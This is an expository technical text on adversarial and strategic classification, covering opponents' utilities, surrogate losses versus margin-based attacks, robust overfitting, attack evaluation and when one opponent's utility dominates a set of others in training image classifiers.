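Tie-breaking can even determine whether a best classifier exists. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score at or above a threshold, unqualified applicants score 50, and approval is worth exactly ten points of effort to them. Under the rule of Hardt and colleagues, indifferent applicants stay where they are, so a threshold of 60 keeps them out. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) uses the opposite rule, under which indifferent applicants seek approval, so the bank must set its threshold above 60. If there are qualified applicants at every score just above 60 who cannot alter their files, any such threshold turns some of them away, and a slightly lower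 one that is still above 60 would always be better. Sinha points out more generally that a pessimistic equilibrium need not exist.

### Opponents who make mistakes

The feasibility bound applies to a clumsy vandal, or one who has misunderstood the classifier, just as it applies to rain and dirt. Training against a single non-adversarial utility gives no such protection. Classifier B makes no errors against an opponent who wants "yield" and understands B. But if this opponent designs stickers by testing them on classifier C, where they do produce "yield", the same stickers might cause B to classify as many as five of the ten signs as "speed limit 45". Classifier A's error stays at 0.4 or below regardless of who tampers with the signs or how badly they do it.

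Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study a follower whose behavior lies between perfectly rational and arbitrary. The follower may choose any response whose payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and the leader prepares for the one that is worst for the leader. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the payoff the leader can guarantee never rises, and it eventually equals the maxmin payoff, which the leader can guarantee against any response. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $g$, the leader loses at most $\varepsilon/g$ compared with facing a perfectly rational follower. Here $g$ is the margin by which the leader can make the follower prefer any given response.

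Preparing for the worst case can be a poor strategy when the follower makes only small mistakes. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the maxmin strategy and the best strategy against a perfectly rational follower both guarantee the leader at least 0.25 less than the best strategy against a slightly irrational follower. The road-sign game, however, has no such intermediate strategy. Gan and colleagues' definition resolves ties against the leader, so if the utility table has zeros on the diagonal, even the smallest allowance for mistakes results in adversarial training.

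People who alter their own data may also respond less rationally than the learner expects. For example, suppose a marketplace grades second-hand items from photographs. Its classifier scores each photograph and outputs "good" if the score reaches a whole-number threshold, and "worn" otherwise. Five worn items score 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5. Five good items score 4, 6, 8, 9 and 9. If nobody alters a photograph, the best threshold is 6, which misclassifies only one of the ten items, the good one that scores 4.

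Now suppose that every seller wants the label "good" and that better lighting can add up to two points. The best threshold becomes 8, again with one error. If the sellers don't improve their lighting, the good item that scores 6 also falls below the threshold, and the error doubles to 0.2. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, call this over-defence. They trace it to biases such as loss aversion, which makes the effort of altering one's data seem larger than the benefit. They also describe under-defence, in which people alter their data more than the benefit justifies. If sellers retouch their photographs to add three points, both worn items that score 5 reach the threshold, and the error is 0.3.

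A worst-case guarantee covers sellers who do nothing, because the unaltered photograph is in $\Delta$. It covers overeager sellers only if the learner put into $\Delta$ every change sellers can make, not just those a sensible seller would find worthwhile.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) models a population as a random mixture of response types, including some that are uninformed or not strategic at all. This can reduce the drawbacks of worst-case training, but it requires some knowledge of the mixture.

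### When the opponent's changes help

Ehrenberg and colleagues place their method between ordinary and adversarial training with the ordering

$$\min_f\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big]\;\le\;\min_f\max_{u\in U}L_u(f)\;\le\;\min_f\max_{u\in\Lambda}L_u(f).$$

From left to right, these are the lowest achievable clean, strategic and adversarial errors. The right-hand inequality holds because $U$ is a subset of $\Lambda$. The left-hand inequality means that an opponent never makes the learner's task easier. Ehrenberg and colleagues state it under the condition that every table in $U$ has zeros on the diagonal.

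The condition matters for photographs that the classifier already misreads. If a label within reach benefits the opponent, that label is wrong, so the photograph remains an error. If no label within reach benefits the opponent, the opponent leaves the photograph alone, and it is still an error. This second case requires the do-nothing rule to hold for every utility in $U$, not only the zero utility. Without the rule, an opponent who wants "yield" but cannot reach it would be indifferent among the other labels, and might correct the error by turning a misread sign back into "stop".

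In another respect, the condition is stricter than necessary. The strategic error is a maximum over $U$, so it is at least the clean error if even one table in $U$ has zeros on the diagonal.

The left-hand inequality can fail, depending on what sellers want. In an appendix, Ehrenberg and colleagues consider opponents who rank the labels and gain 1 from any label at least as high as the true one. This includes the true label itself, so the diagonal contains ones. Suppose that the marketplace keeps its threshold at 6 and all its sellers have this utility. The seller of the good item that scores 4 improves the photograph, which raises the score by two points, and gets the right grade. The sellers of worn items already gain 1 from the label "worn", so they change nothing. The strategic error is zero, below the lowest clean error of 0.1. The lowest error is 0.4 against an opponent who wants any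 error and can move scores by two points in either direction.

In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) call a task incentive-aligned if some classifier makes no more errors on altered inputs than the best classifier makes on unaltered ones. They have in mind services such as recommendation systems, whose users also want accurate predictions.

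Unequal costs can reverse the left-hand inequality even when the diagonal is zero. Suppose the classifier already reads a stop sign as "speed limit 45", at a cost of 10, and an opponent who wants the output "yield" succeeds in changing it. The classifier still misreads the sign, but the cost falls to 1.

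## When training replaces the error rate with a smooth loss

The proof that the two readings agree concerns the 0-1 loss, but nobody trains a neural network directly on that loss, because training relies on gradients. A program calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect the loss, then moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers it. A tiny change almost never alters the network's output label, so the 0-1 loss stays the same and its gradient is zero. At the rare points where the label flips, the loss jumps and has no gradient. The same problem arises when the simulated opponent adjusts pixels to raise the loss.

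The usual surrogate loss is cross-entropy. The network computes a score $z_j$ for each label, converts the scores into probabilities $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$, and outputs the label with the highest probability. The cross-entropy for an input with true label $y$ is $-\ln p_y$, which varies smoothly with the scores.

Replacing the error rate with cross-entropy works well for a learner on unaltered inputs. If the network makes an error, some wrong label has at least as much probability as the true one, so the true label's probability $p_y$ is at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ is therefore never below the 0-1 loss, and a learner who lowers its average also lowers an upper bound on the error rate. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same property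 does not help the opponent, because raising an upper bound on the error rate need not raise the error rate itself.

### A harmless change with a higher loss

An example from Robey and colleagues is easy to work through with ten labels. Suppose an opponent can alter a photograph in either of two ways. A diffuse change spreads the network's probability almost evenly over all ten labels, while a focused change splits it between only two.

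| Change | Probability of the true label | Highest probability of a wrong label | Cross-entropy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | correct |
| Focused | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | error |

An opponent who maximises cross-entropy picks the diffuse change, which does no harm. An opponent with the adversarial utility picks the focused one.

The problem can grow with the number of labels. With $K$ labels, the true label can be the top prediction with a probability just above $1/K$, so the cross-entropy of a correct output can be almost $\ln K$, which is 2.30 for ten labels and 4.61 for a hundred. An error can have a cross-entropy barely above 0.69. Between these two values, cross-entropy does not determine whether the output is right. With two labels the range disappears, so if any allowed change can cause an error, every allowed change that maximises cross-entropy causes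 one.

Training with cross-entropy on both sides therefore assumes a known opponent whose aim no utility table can express, because the aim depends on the network's probabilities and not only on the label it outputs. The feasibility bound still applies, so this opponent never does more harm than one with the adversarial utility. But it may do less, so the step of the proof in which the opponent reaches the bound no longer holds.

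An appendix by Robey and colleagues gives a geometric example of how this can happen. Each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the scores are $-x_2$ for "stop", $-x_1$ for "yield" and $x_1$ for "speed limit 45". A stop sign at $(0,-1)$ has scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the opponent can move it up to 0.8. Within that distance, cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where it is 0.97, but the scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the output is still "stop". A diagonal move to about $(0.57,-0.43)$ gives a lower cross-entropy of 0.92, but changes the output to "speed limit 45", which scores 0.57 against 0.43 for "stop". The scores for the two wrong labels increase in opposite directions, and the point that maximises cross-entropy lies midway between them.

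*Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same thing in a real CIFAR-10 photograph, with changes limited to 8/255. One change reduced the true label's probability to 30.25%, for a cross-entropy of 1.196, but the classifier was still correct because no other label had more than 20.24%. Another change left the true label with 34.74%, for a lower cross-entropy of 1.057, but caused an error because a wrong label had 57.45%.

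Robey and colleagues conclude that the surrogate removes all guarantees about the trained classifier's robustness. That goes too far. Write $\ell$ for cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ and $\delta^*$ for a change that causes an error if any allowed change can. Then

$$\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta^*)\neq y\}\;\le\;\ell(x+\delta^*)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(x+\delta).$$

Ordinary adversarial training minimises the average of the right-hand term, so a low average still bounds the adversarial error from above if training finds the true maximum. But the bound can be very loose. In the example with ten labels, the three terms are 1, 1.03 and 3.18. The learner also trains the classifier on the diffuse change, which the classifier already labels correctly, and never on the focused one.

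### One attack for each wrong label

Robey and colleagues keep cross-entropy for the learner and give the opponent a different objective, the margin $z_j-z_y$, which is the lead of a wrong label $j$ over the true one. Their training procedure repeats four steps:

1. For each wrong label $j$, search $\Delta$ for the change that makes the margin $z_j-z_y$ as large as possible.
2. Compare the results for all the wrong labels and keep the change with the largest margin.
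3. If that margin is positive, the change causes an error. If it is negative, no allowed change does.
4. Adjust the classifier to lower the cross-entropy on the changed photograph.

They call the first two steps BETA, for "best targeted attack", and the whole procedure BETA adversarial training. The margin for a single label is a difference between two scores, so it has a useful gradient. Unlike the largest cross-entropy, the largest margin also determines whether an error is possible. However, the second half of step 3 is only true if the search in step 1 finds the real maximum.

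Each search in step 1 simulates an opponent who wants one particular wrong label. The method works because

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}=\max_{j\neq y}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=j\}.$$

An allowed change can cause an error exactly when it can produce at least one of the wrong labels. BETA therefore takes the worst of several single-target opponents for each photograph, which recovers the adversarial utility. Choosing one opponent for all photographs would not be enough. Against classifier A, either single-target opponent alone causes an error of 0.2, but picking whichever one succeeds on each photograph gives the full adversarial error of 0.4.

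The procedure is "non-zero-sum" because the opponent maximises a margin while the learner minimises cross-entropy. However, the opponent still aims to cause errors, and the two formulas approximate the zero-sum game over errors.

### Training against the corrected opponent

Robey and colleagues' most striking result concerns robust overfitting. During adversarial training, accuracy on altered test photographs often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), then declines as training continues, even though accuracy on the altered training photographs keeps improving. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it with a 40-step version of the standard attack, PGD, which raises cross-entropy step by step:

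| Training method | Clean accuracy, best version | Accuracy under attack, best version | Accuracy under attack, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% |
| BETA adversarial training, 10 attack steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% |
| BETA adversarial training, 20 attack steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% |

With ten attack steps, BETA training almost eliminated the decline. But its best version was no more robust to this attack than the best version from ordinary training, so BETA mainly improves clean accuracy for a learner who saves the best version during training. Twenty steps improved robustness but required more computation, and BETA already needs a lot because it runs nine attacks on every photograph in a ten-label dataset.

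Robey and colleagues infer that the wrong surrogate causes robust overfitting. Their experiment shows that changing the opponent's objective can prevent the decline, but other remedies also work, which weakens the evidence for their explanation. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), for example, a method called ReBAT went from 50.72% at its best to 50.70% at the end of training under a stronger attack. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) proposes instead that the network memorises fragile features of the training photographs after the learning rate drops. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the decline was milder with a limit of 2/255 than with larger limits, which could fit either explanation.

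Separate evidence suggests that training against a better-aimed opponent helps. Liu and colleagues built an attack that widens the gap between the highest wrong probability and the true label's probability, and used it in place of PGD in five training methods. With the same number of attack steps, average error fell by 2.03 percentage points on unaltered photographs and by 2.20 points under attack. Their attack also searches in several stages, so the new objective may not be the only cause of the improvement.

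The learner's loss can also cause errors. A loss is consistent if driving its average to the lowest possible value also drives the error rate to its lowest. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex surrogate loss is consistent when an opponent alters inputs. Cross-entropy, which is convex, is therefore not consistent in this setting, although it is in ordinary classification.

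Suppose, for example, that each sign is "stop" or "yield" with equal probability, and the photographs contain no information about which. A classifier that always outputs "stop" has an error of 1/2, and no opponent can increase it. Another classifier gives a probability of 0.501 to "stop" on some photographs and to "yield" on others, in such a fine pattern that an opponent can alter any photograph to get either output. The opponent can therefore make this classifier wrong every time. Yet the classifier's cross-entropy under attack is 0.695, barely above the lowest achievable value of 0.693. With two labels, an opponent that maximises cross-entropy already finds every possible error, so correcting the opponent's objective would not help here.

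Frank and Niles-Weed give the exact condition for two labels in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023). Let $\phi(\alpha)$ be the loss when the score in favour of the true label is $\alpha$. The loss is consistent under attack if and only if

$$\inf_{\alpha}\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big)<\phi(0).$$

On a photograph that is equally likely to show either sign, some definite answer must therefore have a lower average loss than a score of zero. No convex loss meets this condition. One loss that does is 1 for all negative scores and falls in a straight line from 1 at a score of zero to 0 at a score of $\rho$. Its average is 1/2 at $\alpha=\rho$, compared with 1 at zero. However, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes that convex losses can still be consistent for particular distributions.

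### Finding the errors in a finished classifier

The opponent's objective also matters after training, when testers estimate adversarial accuracy. Many use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that is standard on public leaderboards. Robey and colleagues ran BETA on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. Its accuracy estimates were only 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's, and it ran 5.11 times faster on average. But one of AutoAttack's components, which also attacks wrong labels one at a time, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine classifiers with the same number of steps. The results are therefore better evidence for attacking each label separately than for BETA in particular. Gowal and colleagues had already proposed such an attack in 2019, with a proof for linear classifiers only.

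In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) later compared objectives on 29 robust classifiers. They ran PGD once with cross-entropy and once with the margin of the highest-scoring wrong label over the correct one. PGD found more errors with the margin on all 18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred labels. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the accuracy estimate was 74.96% with cross-entropy and 69.52% with the margin. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with a thousand labels, cross-entropy did slightly better on three of eleven classifiers. On one of them, it gave an accuracy estimate of 58.42%, compared with 58.63% for the margin.

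Those reversals don't contradict the mathematics of the margin, which assumes that the search finds the maximum. A search that follows gradients can get stuck, and Xie and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy explores more directions because it raises the scores of all the wrong labels. Their own objective, the difference between the highest wrong probability and the true label's probability, beat both cross-entropy and the margin on every classifier they tested. It is positive exactly when the margin is, so the two would find the same errors if the search were perfect. AutoAttack misses some errors too, since Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks and got accuracy estimates up to 0.99 points lower.

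### A weaker result from a stronger opponent

An anomaly in Ehrenberg and colleagues' main results shows how far off such an estimate can be. They tested a VGG network, an older type of image classifier, on GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign. The network had no adversarial training and labelled 95.1% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Semantic opponents gain only when the network mistakes a sign for another of the same shape (circular or triangular), and anti-semantic opponents gain only when it mistakes a sign for one of the other shape.

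With exact best responses, the feasibility bound would prevent either kind of opponent from pushing accuracy below the adversarial accuracy. Yet the network scored 5.8% against the semantic attack, 14.6% against the anti-semantic attack and 15.4% against the adversarial attack. On at least about 1,200 of the 12,630 test photographs, therefore, the adversarial attack failed where the semantic attack succeeded. Because all three attacks used the same perturbation set, the network's true adversarial accuracy is at most 5.8%. A VGG network on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.6% against the three attacks in the same order, but the other two types of network on GTSRB did not.

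The adversarial attack lowered the true label's probability, as maximizing cross-entropy does, while the semantic and anti-semantic attacks raised the probability of one of the labels the opponent wanted. So the adversarial attack may have produced diffuse changes where focused ones would have caused errors.

Rounding can also make an attack fail. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that if a network is almost certain of the true label, the gradient of its cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On one CIFAR-10 network, the gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value, and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which never changes the output label, made the attack much more effective. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations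 for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses these rounding errors and chooses the constant according to the gap between the two highest scores. An attack that raises the logarithm of a wrong label's probability largely avoids the problem, because its gradient stays large while that label is unlikely.

Overconfidence is a plausible cause for a network without adversarial training, but a less obvious one for another VGG network, which Ehrenberg and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 against anti-semantic opponents. That network scored 23.8% against semantic targets and 25% against the adversarial attack. The published figures do not separate the two causes.

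The same difference in objectives affects training. Ehrenberg and colleagues' adversarial training simulates an opponent who lowers the true label's probability, whereas their strategic training simulates one who raises the probability of a wanted label. When the strategically trained network does better, part of the reason may be that its simulated opponent was more competent. They could isolate the effect of the opponent's aim by running their strategic procedure with every wrong label as a target and comparing the result with training on a smaller set of targets.

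## Smaller sets of possible opponents

A learner who knows something about the opponent's aims can train against fewer utilities than the universal set contains. Ehrenberg and colleagues call this strategic training. If the learner settles on a single utility $u$, it solves $\min_f L_u(f)$, where $L_u(f)$ is again the expected 0-1 loss against that opponent. If it can only narrow the opponent down to an uncertainty set $U$, it solves

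$$\min_f\;\max_{u\in U}\;L_u(f).$$

Training against a set usually takes more work than training against one opponent, because the learner has to find the worst utility in $U$ for every classifier it considers. It can skip this search if $U$ has a dominating utility, one whose opponent does at least as much harm as any other in the set, whatever the classifier. Training against that one opponent then protects against the whole set.

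### When one opponent can stand in for many

The targets of a utility are the wrong labels that its owner gains from:

$$T_u(y)=\{y'\neq y : u(y,y')>0\}.$$

For a stop sign, the yield-seeking opponent succeeds only if the model outputs "yield", while an opponent with the adversarial utility succeeds with any wrong label. The set of labels that an allowed change can produce is $R(x)=\{f(x+\delta):\delta\in\Delta\}$.

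The domination lemma assumes that the classifier is deterministic, the learner uses the 0-1 loss, every utility table has zeros on the diagonal, and an opponent with no target within reach leaves the photograph unchanged. Under these assumptions, if $T_v(y)\subseteq T_u(y)$ for every true label $y$, then an opponent with utility $u$ does at least as much harm on every photograph as one with utility $v$. Averaging over photographs gives $L_v(f)\le L_u(f)$ for every classifier $f$.

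1. Take a photograph that the classifier misreads without interference. With zeros on the diagonal and the do-nothing rule, neither opponent ever corrects a mistake, so the loss is 1 against both.

2. Take a photograph that the classifier reads correctly. An opponent causes an error exactly when $R(x)$ contains one of its targets, because a target brings a positive gain and the correct label brings zero.

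3. If $R(x)$ contains a target of $v$, that label is also a target of $u$. So whenever the opponent with utility $v$ causes an error, the opponent with utility $u$ does too.

Dominance does not depend on the size of the gains. An opponent who gains 0.01 from "yield" and 0.01 from "speed limit 45" dominates one who gains 1 from "yield" alone. Ehrenberg and colleagues compare the tables entry by entry and state that training against $u^*$ protects against every $u$ with $u\le u^*$. With zeros on the diagonal, this follows from the lemma, since a positive entry in $u$ requires a positive entry in $u^*$. But the condition $u\le u^*$ is stricter than necessary and does not cover the example above, where the dominant opponent gains only 0.01 from "yield".

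The ordering holds for every possible classifier only if $u$ has every target that $v$ has. If $v$ has a target that $u$ lacks, then against a classifier vulnerable only to that target, the opponent with utility $v$ causes errors and the opponent with utility $u$ causes none. In the earlier example, classifier B is vulnerable only to "speed limit 45" and classifier C only to "yield", so neither the yield-seeking nor the speed-seeking opponent dominates the other.

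### Errors within a group and errors across groups

Ehrenberg and colleagues' semantic opponents form one uncertainty set, and their anti-semantic opponents form another. The classes are split into two groups, by shape for road signs and into six animals and four vehicles for CIFAR-10. A semantic opponent can benefit only from mistakes within a group, such as labelling a cat "dog", and an anti-semantic opponent only from mistakes across groups, such as labelling a cat "truck". Of the 90 possible label changes in CIFAR-10, 42 stay within a group ($6\times5+4\times3$) and 48 cross between groups.

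Even if the learner considers only tables of zeros and ones, there are $2^{42}$ semantic tables, about four trillion, and $2^{48}$ anti-semantic ones. The lemma reduces each set to the one table that has a 1 for every label change of that set's kind. For example, an opponent who wants cats to be classified as dogs can't do more harm than one who accepts any confusion between two animals or two vehicles.

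Zhang and Evans sorted errors this way before strategic training was introduced. They used tables of zeros and ones to mark which label changes matter. Two of their CIFAR-10 tasks covered the 24 changes from animal to vehicle and the 24 from vehicle to animal, which together make up the anti-semantic targets. Their training objective has one term for ordinary mistakes and another for the marked changes, and they tuned the relative weight of the two terms for each task. Strategic training has no such weight because it counts every misclassified photograph as one error, whether or not an opponent contributed to the error.

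In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) studied altered images that a network puts in the wrong group of labels, on the grounds that mistaking a pedestrian for a car is worse than mistaking a car for a bus. Their attack tries each label outside the true group in turn and stops at the first success. If each search finds an allowed change that produces its target label whenever one exists, this attack is a best response for the dominating anti-semantic opponent.

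Testing for confusion between animals and vehicles requires a special attack because the standard one usually causes errors within a group. On three CIFAR-10 networks, 76% to 80% of the wrong labels it caused were still in the right group, compared with about 47% for wrong labels drawn at random. An attack that accepts any error tends to stop at a similar label, so counting how often it turns an animal into a vehicle underestimates how often an opponent seeking that error could cause it.

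### What breaks the lemma

The zeros on the diagonal are essential. Without them, an opponent could gain 1 from "stop" and only 0.9 from "yield", and would then leave a correctly read stop sign alone, as in the earlier entry-by-entry comparison of tables.

Counting as targets only the labels that an opponent prefers to the correct one repairs the lemma for photographs that the classifier already labels correctly, but not for the rest. Suppose the classifier labels a stop sign "yield", and the allowed changes to the photograph can change that label only to "stop". An opponent who gains 1 from "speed limit 45" and 0.5 from "stop" will correct the mistake. An opponent with zero utility for every label has no targets and leaves the mistake in place, which is worse for the learner.

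A randomised classifier, which outputs each label with some probability, causes a different kind of failure. Suppose that a photograph has three possible wrong labels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and that the opponent can choose between two changes:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Correct label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Change 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

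An opponent who gains 1 from either $a$ or $b$ expects 0.5 from change 1 and 0.6 from change 2, so it picks change 2 and the learner loses 0.6. An opponent who gains only from $a$ picks change 1, and the learner loses 0.8. The opponent with more targets does less harm because the extra damage from change 1 comes from $c$, which neither opponent cares about. The adversarial utility still dominates every other utility, since an opponent with that utility expects to gain what the learner expects to lose.

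The ordering can also fail when some errors do more harm than others or when opponents are careless, the same conditions that complicated the equivalence of the two readings. An opponent who accepts either wrong label may settle for the less harmful error. An opponent who tries for "yield" and fails may cause an error that a more ambitious but more careful opponent would not have caused.

### A set without a dominating member

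Suppose the car maker knows that the person altering stop signs wants them read as either "yield" or "speed limit 45", but doesn't know which. Neither opponent does more damage against every classifier, so the learner has to account for both. The table repeats the three earlier classifiers and adds a fourth, D. An opponent can make D give any wrong label it chooses to three of the ten photographs.

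| Classifier | Yield-seeking opponent | Speed-seeking opponent | Worst of the two | Adversarial opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A learner that trains against both possible opponents picks A, with a worst-case error of 0.2. It would pick B if it knew the opponent wanted "yield", and C if it knew the opponent wanted "speed limit 45". Always retraining against whichever opponent currently does more harm would not lead it to A either. Starting from B, it would train against the speed-seeking opponent and get C, then train against the yield-seeking opponent and return to B.

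Without D, adversarial training would also pick A, but the worst-case error it calculates would be 0.4, twice what either opponent can cause. With D available, it picks D. The car maker then has an error of 0.3 instead of 0.2 against each opponent, but is better protected against someone who would accept either label.

Even if no opponent in a set is the worst for every possible classifier, one can still be the worst for every classifier under consideration. If the car maker had to choose between A and B, the speed-seeking opponent would do at least as much harm as the yield-seeking one in both cases, so the car maker would need to consider only the speed-seeking one. This shortcut is unreliable in training, which keeps producing new classifiers for which another opponent may be worse.

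### One opponent for everyone, or one for each photograph

In the objective for a set $U$, the maximum stands outside the expectation. The learner assumes that one opponent, with one aim, alters all the photographs. It could instead assume a separate worst opponent for each true label, or for each photograph. Write $\ell_u(x,y)$ for the loss on one photograph against an opponent with utility $u$. Then

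$$\max_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}[\ell_u]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}[\ell_u\mid y]\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{u\in U}\ell_u\Big].$$

From left to right, the formula allows one utility for the whole population, one for each true label, and one for each photograph. Each step gives the opponents more freedom, so the error never decreases. For classifier A and the pair of opponents above, the values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The first two are equal because all ten photographs show stop signs. The last is higher because the two opponents succeed on different photographs.

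Assuming the worst single opponent and assuming the worst opponent for each kind of sign can give different errors when the photographs show different signs. For example, one opponent might want traffic to go faster and gain from any label that permits a higher speed than the true sign, while another wants the reverse. A classifier has ten stop signs and ten speed limit signs to read, and the only errors either opponent can cause are to have four of each read as "yield". The first opponent gains only from altering the stop signs, and the second only from altering the speed limit signs, so each causes an error of 4/20, or 0.2. If the learner assumes the worst opponent for each kind of sign, the error is 8/20, or 0.4.

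When each photograph has its own opponent, a single utility can always replace the set of opponents' utilities, although it may not be a member of the set. Under the lemma's assumptions, this utility is the table that combines the targets of all the members, because an error is possible if any member's target is within reach. For the yield-seeking and speed-seeking pair, an opponent with the combined table does as much harm to stop signs as one with the adversarial utility.

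One opponent that changes its aim from photograph to photograph is also equivalent to many opponents that divide the photographs among themselves. *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves the general rule, known as the principle of interchangeability. If a choice may depend on the sample, the average of the highest values equals the highest average. The rule requires technical conditions when there are infinitely many options, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) works them out for opponents who choose among altered inputs. For a finite set of utilities, the rule follows directly.

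The combined table also limits how far the population version can fall below the adversarial error. If the targets of $n$ members of $U$ together include every wrong label, then the adversarial loss on each photograph is at most the sum of the losses against those $n$ opponents, so at least one of them causes at least $1/n$ of the adversarial error. For a learner who is unsure whether its opponent is semantic or anti-semantic, $n = 2$, and the worst-case error is at best half the adversarial error.

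Which version is appropriate depends on who alters the inputs. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), an earlier paper by Levanon and Rosenfeld, put the maximum outside the sum over the data because it assumed that everyone faced the same unknown costs of changing their features. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), by Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, by contrast, each data point has its own number $r$, which measures the preference for the label $+1$ over $-1$. Their example is early COVID-19 testing, where people who could work from home often wanted a test and some people on low incomes did not because they feared losing pay.

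Adversarial classification is the special case of Sundaram and colleagues' model in which each point prefers the opposite of its true label. However, their learner sees the preferences in its training data and averages over them, so it faces a mixture of opponents rather than a worst case. They found that a milder opponent can make the learner's computation harder. When every data point has the same costs of moving, an efficient algorithm can fit a linear classifier to adversarial preferences, but the problem is NP-hard for preferences in general, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

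A training program can also switch from one version to another by accident. Programs process photographs in small batches, and the worst utility for a batch may not be the worst for the population. If the program picks the worse of the two opponents anew for each batch, classifier A's average error is 0.4 with one photograph per batch and 0.36 with two randomly drawn photographs. It approaches the correct value of 0.2 only as the batches grow.

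### Choosing the worst utility label by label

A single-target opponent gains from exactly one wrong label for each true label. With ten classes, there are $9^{10}$ such opponents, about 3.5 billion, and none dominates another. With the 43 classes of German road signs, there are about $6\times10^{69}$.

The learner can nevertheless find the worst one quickly. Only the "stop" row of a utility table affects photographs of stop signs, and the choice of target in that row places no restriction on any other row. The maximum therefore splits into one small problem per true label:

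$$\max_{u\in U}L_u(f)=\sum_y P(y)\,\max_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}[\ell_u\mid y],$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of photographs with true label $y$. The program attacks each photograph once for every wrong label, counts the successes and keeps the most successful target for each true label. With ten classes this takes nine attacks per photograph. The same nine attacks are enough if the opponent has, say, four targets per true label. They show which wrong labels are within reach, and the program only has to compare 126 combinations of four for each true label.

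All photographs with the same true label must share a target. If the program could pick a new target for each photograph, it would recover the adversarial utility, as the BETA method of Robey and colleagues does. Nine opponents with one target per true label can cover all 90 label changes, so the worst of them may cause as little as a ninth of the adversarial error.

Researchers who study robust Markov decision processes, which model repeated decisions when the probabilities of moving between states are uncertain, call the same condition rectangularity. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) defines an uncertainty set as rectangular if the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state independently of the others. One of his examples is not rectangular because a single unknown number governs the moves out of two states, so choosing its worst value for one state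 also fixes its value for the other. A simple test for rectangularity is whether every state-by-state mixture of two members of the set is also a member. To apply the test to utilities, the learner mixes rows instead of states.

Preference orders fail the test. An opponent with a preference order has a single ranking of all the labels and gains whenever the classifier outputs a label ranked above the true one. The faster-traffic opponent ranks "speed limit 45" above "yield" and "yield" above "stop", and the slower-traffic opponent has the opposite ranking. A mixture with the "stop" row from the first and the "speed limit 45" row from the second gains from turning "stop" into "speed limit 45" and "speed limit 45" into "stop", which is impossible under a single ranking.

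For any two labels, a strict ranking permits a gain in only one direction, so it allows exactly 45 of the 90 label changes. Zhang and Evans had used such a ranking for handwritten digits, to model a cheque forger who profits from turning a digit into a larger one, and had also tested the reverse. Any ranking and its reverse together cover all 90 changes, so the worst ranking always causes at least half the adversarial error. In the traffic example it causes exactly half, 0.2 against 0.4.

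If a learner ignored the coupling and picked the worst ranking separately for each true label, it would be back to adversarial training. For stop signs it would pick a ranking with "stop" at the bottom, for yield signs one with "yield" at the bottom, and so on, until every wrong label was a target. The sets therefore respond differently to the same change in assumptions:

| Uncertainty set | One opponent for all photographs | One per true label | One per photograph |
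|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | all errors within a group | all errors within a group | all errors within a group |
| Single-target | worst target for each true label | worst target for each true label | all errors |
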